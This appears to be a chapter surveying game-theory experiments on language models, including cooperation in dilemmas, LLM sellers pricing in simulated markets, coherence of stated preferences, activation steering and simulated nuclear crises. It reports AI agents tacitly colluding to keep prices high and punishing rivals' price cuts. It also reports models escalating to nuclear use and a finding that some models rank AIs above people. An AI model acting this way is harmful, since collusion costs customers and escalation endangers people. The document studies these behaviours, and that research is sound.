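Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in both 2026 studies. In the single-round games of Tewolde and colleagues, where it was told to maximise its own points, it nearly always defected. In Affonso's ten-round games, it always cooperated in the first round and still cooperated in about a third of final rounds. It could evidently find the dominant move in a simple game, so inability probably doesn't explain its cooperation in those final rounds. But the studies also differ in their wording and in whether the players had a shared history, so the comparison doesn't prove that the goal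 caused the difference in play.

A cleaner experiment would give the same model the same public goods game with three different prompts. One would tell it to maximise its own tokens, another to maximise the group's, and the third would state no goal. A model that contributes nothing under the first prompt and everything under the second can work out which contribution serves each goal. Its contribution under the third would then be evidence of what it aims for by default.

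Changing the multiplier could even put a number on that aim. If a player values another player's token at a times its own, giving becomes worthwhile when the multiplier reaches

α = N/(1 + a(N − 1)).

With four players, a model that starts contributing at a multiplier of 1.6 behaves as if a were 0.5, and one that starts at about 2.3 behaves as if a were 0.25. A completely selfish model would not contribute until the multiplier reached 4, where each token comes back in full to the player who contributed it and the dilemma disappears. Inferring a this way requires a single-round game, because in a repeated game a selfish player may also contribute at a lower multiplier if it expects the others to reward it later.

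## Price setting by competing models

In most of the experiments so far, the prompt listed the payoffs, so a model could recognise the game and recall the standard answer. Competition between two sellers involves the same conflict between joint and individual gain as the prisoner's dilemma, but an experimenter can leave the payoffs out of the prompt. The model then sees only prices, sales and profits, and has to work out from them how undercutting affects its profit. Its training data probably included material on cartels and price wars, but it can't set a price just by recalling that the standard answer is to defect.

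### How sellers keep prices high

Suppose two sellers offer the same product and every buyer goes to the cheaper one. At the monopoly price, the market yields a profit of 100 per period, and each seller gets 50. A seller that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost 100. If the other responds with a permanent price war in which both sell at cost, each earns 0 from then on. Keeping the price high is at least as profitable as undercutting when

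50/(1 − δ) ≥ 100, or δ ≥ 1/2.

This is the grim trigger condition with T = 100, R = 50 and P = 0. With n sellers, each gets only 100/n from the high price but could still take nearly 100 by undercutting, so the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n. It is two thirds for three sellers and four fifths for five.

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high in this way without an agreement. The threat works only if sellers notice a price cut, respond to it, and care enough about later profits to be deterred by the response.

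### GPT-4 as a seller

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market. The two products differ a little, so a lower price attracts customers gradually instead of all at once. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

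units. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to produce. The table shows the benchmarks this formula implies.

| What the sellers do | Price | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of a single period | 1.47 | 22.3 each |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 33.8 each |
| One undercuts the monopoly price as profitably as possible | 1.66 and 1.92 | 41.2 and 20.1 |

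Undercutting the monopoly price raises a seller's profit by only about 22% here, whereas it doubled the profit in the simple example. If a cut led both sellers to charge 1.47 forever, they could sustain the monopoly price at any δ above (41.2 − 33.8)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.39.

The agents didn't know the formula. In each period, the prompt gave the production cost, a price ceiling, and both sellers' prices over the last 100 periods, along with the agent's own sales and profits. It also included plans and insights the agent wrote in the previous period. The agents couldn't exchange messages and weren't told that the competitor was a computer. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor.

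The experiment compared two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. One, called the profit prompt here, repeated this goal and warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The other, the undercutting prompt, encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Each prompt was tested in 21 runs of 300 periods in December 2023 and January 2024.

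With the undercutting prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69 and the average profit 28.6, both roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. The remark about selling more didn't give the agents new information. When the researchers later asked whether charging less than a competitor typically sells more, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20.

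### Did fear of a price war raise prices?

The agents' written plans sometimes mentioned price wars, usually as something to avoid. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and let it choose a price again. The tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros lacked this kind of experiment.

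Across 3,024 trials, the new prices averaged 0.039 higher than the originals, or about 4% of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. Because the researchers erased the insights in both tests, the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

The plans therefore influenced the prices. It is less certain that fear of retaliation did, because the inserted sentences also gave direct advice, such as avoiding drastic price drops, which an agent could follow without expecting anything of its competitor. Price wars also came up rarely, in 239 of 88,419 sentences. A better test would insert a sentence that predicts retaliation without recommending a price.

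Fish and colleagues also looked for punishment in the sellers' prices. For each 1.00 that a competitor's previous price was lower, a seller's price was about 0.10 lower with the profit prompt and 0.02 lower with the undercutting prompt. They describe this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments.

Even a seller that ignores the future should charge less after its competitor does, because the most profitable price in a single period depends on the other seller's price. Between the competitive and monopoly levels, that price falls by 0.36 to 0.44 for each 1.00 that the competitor's price falls. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran the same analysis on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b after telling it that only current profit counted, which gave it no reason to punish a competitor. The figure was 0.21, twice GPT-4's.

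### Newer models and different markets

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.2, so high prices persisted despite better reasoning. Tran and Yu ran eight sessions of 100 periods with the same model and prompt. Prices settled close to the monopoly level in two sessions and well above it in one. The other five had low, unequal or still falling prices.

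These results are statistically compatible, although they sound contradictory. Average profit was 1.22 times the competitive level in the longer experiment and 1.14 times in the shorter one, with an uncertainty range of 0.87 to 1.41 in the shorter one. The studies also test different things, since a price can be well above the competitive level without being stable or close to the monopoly price.

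Other models priced near the competitive level. Tran and Yu report results on an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. With the profit prompt, gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.13 and the larger gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.15. GPT-5.2 fell to 0.01 when told in the prompt that future profits didn't count.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, also used the prompt to set how far ahead a seller should look. Their DeepSeek-R1 agents charged about 22% above the competitive price when both were patient, 10% above it when one was patient and the other short-sighted, and roughly the competitive price when both were short-sighted. Prices rose with patience, as the theory predicts. In an earlier test by Fish and colleagues, however, adding to the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit left GPT-4's average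 price at 1.69.

Fish and colleagues present that result as a sign that high prices are robust, since a rational seller who discounts the future should be harder to deter from undercutting. But the words added to the prompt don't specify how much to discount. A seller with δ = 0.99 also prefers earlier profit, and its δ is far above the 0.39 needed to sustain the monopoly price in this market. A prompt that implied a δ below that threshold, such as 0.2, would test the prediction properly.

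The number of sellers also affected prices. In the experiments of Keppo and colleagues, three patient sellers charged 36% above the competitive price, four charged 11% and five only 3%. The decline from three to five fits the rising threshold, but the increase from two to three doesn't. Two patient sellers charged only 7% above the competitive price when one had less access to the other's past prices, which makes price cuts harder to detect.

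Information also had a large effect in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), which tested a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. When the models received the full price history and chose a price every period, they kept prices high. When they instead received a summary of their own results and chose a probability for each possible price once every 25 periods, prices fell almost to the competitive level.

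Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products to find out which difference mattered. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the competitor's prices or summarising the history lowered them most, though results varied widely between the five runs of each version. The models discussed the competitor in 96% to 99% of their notes when they had full histories and visible prices, compared with 3% to 6% when they had neither. With less information, the models may have found it harder to punish the competitor, or they may have searched for a profitable price while paying the competitor little attention.

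### Forcing a price cut

A steady high price, like a long run of mutual cooperation, doesn't show which strategies produced it. Each seller might be ready to punish a price cut, or neither may have found that a cut would raise its profit.

Tran and Yu therefore copy a running market, including the sellers' histories and notes. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price by 10% for one period, then let both sellers continue. The original market shows what would have happened without the cut. Both versions use the same random seeds where the software allows, so differences come mainly from the cut.

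Under the market formula, matching a price cut for one period can be enough punishment to make the cut unprofitable. If both sellers charge 1.81, each earns 32.8. A seller that cuts to 1.63 earns about 36.7 in that period, a gain of 3.9. If the competitor then charges 1.63 for one period while the first seller returns to 1.81, the first seller earns only 22.9, a loss of 9.9 that outweighs the earlier gain.

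The table shows results for five of the pairs Tran and Yu tested. The gain is the total effect of the forced cut on the seller that made it, measured in periods of competitive profit.

| Pair of sellers | Price index | Profit relative to competitive level | Share of the 10% cut matched in the next period | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.02 | 0.81 | 14% | +0.98 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained against tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0% | +0.39 |
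| Qwen3 0.6B, trained against a cheater | 1.16 | 1.49 | 100% | −0.18 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 1.09 | 23% | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 1.23 | 1.14 | 101% | −0.49 |

Qwen3 4B charged far more than a monopolist would and earned less than it would have under competition. It could have gained a lot by cutting its price, so the high price was a mistake. Tran and Yu found other signs that untrained models don't work out the best price. In theory, multiplying all prices and costs by ten should not affect the price index, but it did in six of seven tests of open models.

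The two trained Qwen3 0.6B pairs are the clearest evidence that strategies can't be inferred from prices. Tran and Yu trained these models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters so that choices that led to higher profits become more likely. Unlike the models in the earlier experiments, these models learned from their payoffs. One learned never to cut its price after practising against a seller that copied the model's last price. The other learned to match price cuts after practising against a seller that often undercut it. Paired with a copy of itself, each model charged about twice its cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but only the second responded to a forced price cut. The table shows the second model's first training run, and it punished the cut effectively in only four of nine such runs.

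A loss from a forced price cut does not prove that the competitor punished it. In the row for gpt-oss-20b, the cut lost money although the competitor barely responded, because the price was already close to the competitive level and there was little to gain by going lower.

For GPT-5.2, the loss is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the size of the response is more informative. A seller maximising current profit would have matched about 37% of the cut, but GPT-5.2 matched all of it. One of its written plans included the rule "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". It also matched the cuts in full in the two sessions where prices were stable and close to the monopoly level. GPT-5.2 therefore responded more strongly to the cuts it faced than short-term profit would justify.

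### Punishment is not yet equilibrium

A seller that punishes a 10% price cut may still be vulnerable to a smaller cut, a longer one, or one made after a particular history of play. Against the Qwen3 model that had learned to match, cuts of up to 5% still raised the cutter's profit, while cuts of 20% lowered it. That pair was therefore not in equilibrium, although it punished the cut in the table.

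Researchers can check every possible deviation when the seller is a simple enough program. Q-learning, the method used in much of the earlier research on pricing algorithms, keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each recent situation. Once learning stops, the table gives the program's complete strategy, and a computer can calculate the best reply to it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) does this for 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers. When one seller was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own in 1,013 pairs. Yet in 1,023 pairs, at least one seller could have earned more with a different strategy.

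The count doesn't measure the size of the gain, and a small gain might not matter in practice, as with Forgiver, which narrowly failed the equilibrium test in a very long prisoner's dilemma. But the count does show that some deviation can still be profitable even when punishment is visible. A language model's strategy covers far too many histories for the same calculation, so researchers can only try a selection of deviations, or train another program to exploit the model and measure how much that program gains.

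### The seller or the model?

All these tests treat the language model as the player. In a real market, a firm would choose the model, write the prompt and keep the profits, while the model would choose the prices. Game theory normally assumes that whoever chooses the moves also receives the payoff.

One sentence from the firm can change what the model pursues. Tran and Yu restored one of the GPT-5.2 sessions that had stable high prices and kept the history and written plans, but changed the stated goal to current profit. The model then matched only about 40% of a forced cut instead of all of it, even though matching was still part of its written plan. This result comes from four forced cuts in a single session. The difference between the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt is harder to classify because both state the same top priority. The extra words may have changed the model's goal,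 its willingness to experiment, or its interpretation of what the user wanted.

Another approach is to analyse the game between the people who write the prompts. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) takes this approach, treating a seller's strategy as the rule its model follows under the chosen prompt. Each seller chooses a prompt, the models play, and each seller's payoff is the profit its model earns. A set of prompts is an equilibrium if no seller would gain by changing only its own prompt.

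A firm can benefit from an instruction that stops its model from maximising profit in each period. In the market of Fish and colleagues, suppose one firm instructs its model to charge 1.60 in every period, and the other firm's model always chooses the most profitable reply, about 1.53. The first firm earns 23.6 per period, more than the 22.3 it would earn if both charged the competitive price. Judged as a player, its model is making a mistake, since it would earn 24.6 by charging 1.50 against 1.53. But if it did so, the other model would lower its price in response.

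Fish and colleagues began to examine the game between prompts by pairing a seller using the profit prompt with one using the undercutting prompt. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the undercutting prompt charged less than its competitor and earned more. The choice of prompt therefore looks like a prisoner's dilemma in which the profit prompt is the cooperative move.

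A firm choosing a prompt needs to compare its own profits under each one against the same competitor. Earning more than the other seller isn't enough to show that a prompt is the better choice. If the undercutting prompt is more profitable whichever prompt the competitor uses, both firms will choose it and earn about 28.6 instead of nearly 33.8. Customers will still pay about 1.69, well above the competitive price of 1.47, so competition between prompt writers would not necessarily remove high prices.

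Two prompts are also a very small set of strategies. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) considers 24, which combine two models (GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano), four kinds of history and three strategic instructions. The information given to the model is also part of the firm's strategy, since Bichler and colleagues found that it could determine whether prices stayed high. In their market, the model given only summaries priced competitively against itself but took 71% to 72% of the combined profit against four conventional learning programs. A firm facing such programs might choose this version even though two firms using it would compete away most of their profits.

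The firms may not choose independently, either. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), all sellers share one prompt, which another language model repeatedly revises using the results from several markets. If a software company supplied such a prompt to competing firms, it would be making the strategic choice for all of them. To test whether the arrangement was an equilibrium between the firms, a researcher would have to let one firm replace the shared prompt and measure whether its profit rose.

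Firms can also rewrite their prompts when profits fall. A firm that loses customers to a competitor with a more aggressive prompt might switch to an aggressive prompt too, until the competitor gives in. The firms are then playing a repeated game with each other, and testing a model under a fixed prompt would not detect the punishments in that game.

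## What a gap between model and theory says about the model

When a model earns fewer points than it could have, at least one of the theory's assumptions about it must be false, but its moves alone don't show which. The model may care about its partner's points as well as its own. It may expect the wrong move from its partner, stop reasoning too early, choose partly at random, or play a character that the prompt suggests. Economists call this an identification problem. Several explanations fit the same data, and collecting more of the same data won't separate them.

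### How much a cooperator would have to care

Suppose a player in a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 values each of its partner's points at a times one of its own. If the partner defects, cooperating costs the player 1 point and gives the partner 4 more, so it is worthwhile when a is at least 1/4. If the partner cooperates, cooperating costs 2 points and gives the partner 3 more, so a has to be at least 2/3. A player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p should cooperate when

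a ≥ (1 + p)/(4 − p).

We therefore can't infer the weight a from a single cooperative move. The move could come from a player with a weight of 0.3 who expects defection, or from one with a weight of 0.7 who expects cooperation.

Players with weights between 1/4 and 2/3 cooperate with partners they expect to defect and defect on partners they expect to cooperate, which is the reverse of reciprocity. Few models played like that. Llama 3.3 70B came closest in Affonso's games, where it cooperated slightly more often after a defection than after cooperation. The five models that Pal and colleagues questioned always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and four of them never cooperated just after a partner had exploited them. Concern for the partner could explain this pattern in a single round only if the weight were above 2/3 for a partner who had cooperated and below 1/4 for one who had defected,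 so fixed altruism can't explain it. A selfish player can reciprocate, but only while another round may follow.

Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't change these thresholds, because the cost and the benefit change in proportion. But Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) found in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large cooperated less at a tenth of the usual stakes. A fixed weight doesn't explain this either.

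The last round of a public goods game is a cleaner test. A contribution then has the same cost and benefit whatever the others do, so neither a selfish player nor one who puts a fixed weight on others' payoffs should care how the others behaved earlier. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) told models from seven open-weight families that the current round was the last, and either showed or hid the record of earlier rounds. Models trained only on example answers contributed 36% of the time with the record and about 52% without it. For models with further training on preferences or rewards, the rates were 35% and about 47%. On average, the models seem to have reacted to past behaviour that no longer affected the payoff from contributing, though the families differed widely, and hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which could itself have changed the models' choices.

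### Noise that looks like generosity

Random choice can produce the same cooperation rate as concern for others. The table uses the quantal response formula to compare a selfish player with low precision η to a more precise player who gives some weight to its partner's points.

| Player | Cooperates when it expects cooperation | Cooperates when it expects defection |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0, η = 0.5 | 27% | 38% |
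| a = 1/3, η = 1 | 27% | 58% |

A researcher could not tell these players apart by testing them only against reliable cooperators. Also testing them against a reliable defector would distinguish them, as long as the players expected the defection.

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player doesn't have to guess its partner's move because it already knows it. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that GPT-4o cooperated more than people did in such games, and as second mover it continued to cooperate even when the first mover had defected. Wrong beliefs about the partner's move can't explain that. Its cooperation also hardly changed with the payoffs, whereas people cooperated more when the payoffs favored it more. A player that gives its partner's points a moderate weight should switch to defecting once cooperation means giving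 up enough of its own points, so GPT-4o either gave its partner's points a very large weight or mostly ignored the points altogether.

Errors from limited reasoning follow a different pattern, since they should shrink when the prompt guides the model through part of the reasoning. For example, GPT-4 did better in the Battle of the Sexes when Akata and colleagues had it predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

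### Whether training made the models cooperative

Developers first train a base model to continue text. They then train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and finally reward it for answers that people or other models judge to be better. Several researchers attribute the cooperation they see to these later stages. According to *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Brookins and DeBacker took this view in 2024. Huynh and colleagues partly explain the effect of stakes this way.

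The most direct test compares versions of the same model before and after each stage. Liu and colleagues ran this test on their seven model families, using models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. The prompt included up to 40 past rounds, a stated 99% chance of another round and an instruction to maximise long-run points. The table shows average cooperation in five games. In each cell, the first number is for the payoffs most favourable to cooperation and the second is for the least favourable.

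| Game | Base model | After example answers | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60%, 57% | 43%, 34% | 42%, 31% |
| Prisoner's dilemma with donations | 54%, 54% | 16%, 13% | 12%, 9% |
| Shared resource | 68%, 66% | 31%, 27% | 24%, 20% |
| One volunteer is enough | 81%, 70% | 52%, 42% | 46%, 34% |
| Project that needs enough contributors | 87%, 87% | 81%, 75% | 85%, 76% |

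The numbers mostly fall from left to right, by about 40 points in the donation game. They should rise if the later training stages had taught a general habit of cooperating. Longer histories widened the difference between stages. When the prompt showed 40 past rounds instead of two, average cooperation across six games fell by about 1 point for base models, 8 points for models trained on example answers, and 11 points for models after preference or reward training.

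However, some of the apparent loss of cooperation may be a loss of randomness rather than generosity. In the donation game, the base models cooperated 54% of the time whether cooperation brought large benefits or almost none, much as a player tossing a coin would. Randomness can't be the whole explanation, because they cooperated 87% of the time in the project game. In the public goods and donation games, groups of trained models earned less on average than groups of base models, so the later stages did not simply make the models better at earning points.

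The cooperative-training account fits isolated decisions better. In a public goods game with no history and no mention of later rounds, models with preference or reward training contributed about 9 percentage points more often than models trained only on examples. This difference disappeared in repeated play. A developer who tested only single decisions could conclude that the final training stage had made its model more cooperative, and then find no such effect when the model played repeatedly with copies of itself.

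The later training stages also don't all change cooperation in the same direction. Liu and colleagues followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven versions, and a late stage that rewarded the model for following instructions raised its cooperation again. These results refute a general claim about training, but they don't show what happened to GPT-4o or Claude, because all these models are much smaller than the commercial ones in most of the other experiments.

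Training on a game's own rewards can have more specific effects. When Tran and Yu trained two small Qwen sellers, for example, only one learned to match price cuts.

### The words Cooperate and Defect

A second explanation is that models reproduce patterns from human writing. Much of that writing praises cooperation, and some of it discusses the prisoner's dilemma by name, so the labels on the moves should affect how a model plays even when the payoffs stay the same.

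The names of the moves mattered a great deal in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. Llama-3-70B and two Qwen2.5 models (32B and 72B), answering directly, cooperated in all 50 rounds against copies of themselves. Removing the name of the game or changing the scale of the payoffs made little difference, but renaming the moves Circle and Square cut their cooperation to between 36% and 52%. In six randomly generated dilemmas with these neutral labels, the same models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

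The smaller Llama-3-8B cooperated only 2% of the time when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, but about half the time in a neutral task with the same payoffs and the same two labels. Its defection in the named game probably resulted more from the familiar description than from the payoffs, even though it looked like good strategic reasoning.

In the same paper, a comparison with the base model showed that the model already tended to cooperate before instruction tuning, which changed only the strength of that tendency. This supports the view that some of the tendency comes from the pretraining text.

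Imitation is still a loose explanation, because human writing contains examples of almost every way to play. GPT-4o cooperated more than people did in the sequential dilemmas, so it wasn't reproducing the behaviour of experimental subjects. It could have been imitating the advice people give or the behaviour of fictional characters. To make the explanation testable, its supporters would have to say in advance which texts a particular prompt will lead the model to imitate.

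### Coherent choices and the question of motive

The strongest claim that models have preferences of their own comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders and then fitted a utility to every outcome. Each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ², and the probability that a model prefers x to y is

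P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ, the normal distribution function, converts the difference into a probability. The fit improved as models grew larger. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, occurred in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, including some that place AIs above people.

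Coherence is necessary for a utility function, but it doesn't establish a motive. A model asked to compare countries' populations two at a time would also avoid circular answers, because it would draw on a consistent set of facts, but this wouldn't show that it wants countries to be large.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the outcomes models prefer also motivate them. They first reproduced the coherent rankings in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won, and that outcome was one the model had ranked either high or low.

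Judges who didn't know about the promised outcome preferred the high-ranked version 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work produced after an explicit appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognise it.

A defender of the utilities could reply that a model may write equally well for any acceptable cause, just as a conscientious employee works equally hard whether or not a favourite charity benefits. The experiment gives this some support. When the promised outcome was harmful, the model's entry won only 40.5% of comparisons against an entry with no promised outcome, so consequences sometimes affected the work, but the fine-grained ranking made no detectable difference.

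The same distinction applies to points in a game. A model told to maximise its score may simply be following the instruction, without a preference for points that would guide its choices elsewhere. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also cites research that found only moderate coherence in the choices models make when they act, as opposed to the preferences they state.

### A player or a part

Murray Shanahan and colleagues have defended a role-play account, in which a model's answers belong to a character the model adopts in a conversation. The game experiments include obvious cases, such as when Buscemi and colleagues told players to be Hitler and Gandhi. These cases prove little about how models respond to ordinary prompts, since even someone with firm preferences can act a part on request.

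*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) therefore changed the task without assigning the models a character. Five models made more than 1.2 million decisions while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Some decisions were about countries and others were about outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*. The broad order of the outcomes stayed much the same in every setting, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives saved in one region for lives saved in another, changed. The median rate changed by a factor of 2.47.

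The weight a in the prisoner's dilemma is also an exchange rate between a player's own points and its partner's. If a change of setting multiplied a weight of 0.4 by 2.47, raising it to about 0.99, a player that had defected against partners it expected to cooperate would start cooperating with them. Trhlik and colleagues didn't study points in games, so this example shows only what a change of that size could do.

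Removing the setting from the prompt may bring out one more role rather than the model's real preferences. In the questions about countries, all five models ranked richer countries relatively higher when the prompt gave no task than they did on average across the settings.

The results fit neither account in its simplest form. The exchange rates changed between a school essay and a video script, which wouldn't happen with a completely fixed utility function. But the broad ranking stayed the same throughout, which would be unlikely if the model had no stable tendencies.

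### Changing a model from the inside

Researchers can also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They look for a direction, a pattern in these numbers, that separates one kind of response from another. They then strengthen or weaken that pattern and see whether the model's choice changes. Unlike comparing prompts, this doesn't require changing the wording of the game.

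Three papers report large effects.

| Paper | Effect of changing the activations |
|---|---|
| *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* | The probability that Llama-3-8B cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma ranges from 0% to 92.5% |
| *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) | Average giving from an endowment of $100 in the dictator game rises from $15 to $55 |
| *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) | The share of an endowment invested in a trust game rises from 16.4% to 43.2%, or falls to 2.8% |

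The trust game result is the most relevant to stable preferences, because that direction was found in the dictator game. The same direction also changed contributions in a public goods game in the expected way but barely affected the answers to three control questions. One internal variable can therefore influence generosity in several games.

The direction that controls cooperation in Llama-3-8B transfers less well to other games. In a stag hunt, where two players do best if both hunt the stag, strengthening the direction made the model more likely to choose the hare. The hare is the safe option that gives up the joint gain, so the direction can't represent cooperativeness in general. It had no reliable effect in matching pennies, and in the Battle of the Sexes only a very strong intervention changed the model's choice.

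The same paper measures how far each model leans towards cooperation in its final layer, and claims that these values match how the models play when they reason step by step. That isn't true of Llama-3-70B, which had the strongest leaning, at 82%, but defected almost every time when it reasoned step by step.

Weakening a direction doesn't always have the opposite effect of strengthening it. *Persona Vectors in Games* found that suppressing altruism had smaller and less regular effects than increasing it, and didn't reliably make the model more selfish. If altruism and selfishness correspond to separate directions, a single weight *a* is too simple to describe what the model computes.

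These experiments show what a model would do if an internal variable had a different value. They don't show that the variable's usual value explains how the model usually plays, or that this value reflects the model more than a character in the prompt, since prompting the model to play a generous character could raise the same variable. One could test this by measuring the variable in one game, without changing it, and using the measurement to predict the model's choices in another.

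### Three models in a nuclear crisis

If a model has a stable disposition, its play in one game should help predict its play in another. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides material for such a test. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through simulated crises. On each turn, each of the two models forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored them on a scale from −95 to 1,000 that the models didn't see.

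Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against its own copy, for a total of 21 games. Twelve of the games had a deadline. The table leaves out the three games between copies.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack) with one. Claude's median stayed at about 850.

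GPT-5.2 played mostly Claude in games without a deadline and mostly Gemini in games with one. But in its six games against Claude, it lost all three without a deadline and won all three with one. If its three wins had been randomly distributed among those six games, the chance of all three being in the deadline games would have been 1 in 20. The games with deadlines also had particular stories, such as a fight for a regime's survival, while the others concerned alliances and shifts of power. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

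Game theory gives some reason to expect more aggression near a deadline. The opponent has little or no time left to retaliate, as in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, and a player who is about to lose has little to protect. But the simulation has no table of payoffs, so nobody can calculate how far GPT-5.2's restraint in the longer games was from the best reply.

Payne suggests that training on human feedback taught GPT-5.2 to value avoiding escalation, and that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome this restraint. He notes that he can't prove this without access to OpenAI's training. One piece of evidence is that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It reached that level twice, but only because the simulation sometimes randomly replaced an action with a more extreme one.

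Wrong beliefs could also explain part of the restraint. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's forecasts of its opponent's escalation were too low by an average of 43 points on Payne's scale. A player that expects moderation has less reason to escalate, and without a deadline it can also wait for its position to improve. But GPT-5.2 sometimes held back even when it predicted that its opponent would take advantage of its restraint.

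None of the models made a concession in any of the 21 games, although eight of the available actions were concessions. That is hard to reconcile with the models having a general habit of accommodation, whether they got it from training or from human text.

Some of the models' apparent personalities also came from the prompt. Payne describes Gemini as a madman who used unpredictability as a strategy, but the prompt told every model that played one of the two leaders that he was unpredictable. Claude wrote about its unpredictable reputation when it played him. The role doesn't explain all of the behavior, though, because Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none, even though one of the two copies in GPT-5.2's game against itself must have played that leader.

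### Does a profile predict the next game?

Payne sees striking parallels with the strategic fingerprints from his earlier prisoner's dilemma tournaments. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account of the simulations, again describes OpenAI's model as hoping for the best, Claude as flexible and Gemini as ruthless. The tournaments used older models, so the comparison is between different models from the same three companies. Three descriptions can be matched to three companies in six ways, so a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six.

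The most specific prediction drawn from the fingerprints, about how models respond to a deadline, also fails. GPT-5.2 was the model most affected by a deadline in the crisis games, but the tournaments suggested that OpenAI's model would be the least affected. When tournament matches became very short, Gemini switched to defection while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini went on cooperating. Because GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini are different models, the failure is evidence against a lasting company style, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-4o mini has a stable disposition of its own.

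We can compare Claude Sonnet 4's play in two games because both Pal and colleagues and Payne tested it. In Pal and colleagues' ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two copies cooperated in every round. In Payne's simulation, two copies had used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. A researcher who had classified the model as Forgiver would not have predicted the second result.

But the two games reward different things. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can both do well, whereas Payne's crises ended with a winner and a loser. A player trying to succeed at each task could cooperate in the first and escalate in the second, so the contrast doesn't prove that Claude's preferences changed. A label such as "forgiving" describes behaviour under one set of incentives and doesn't predict behaviour when those incentives change.

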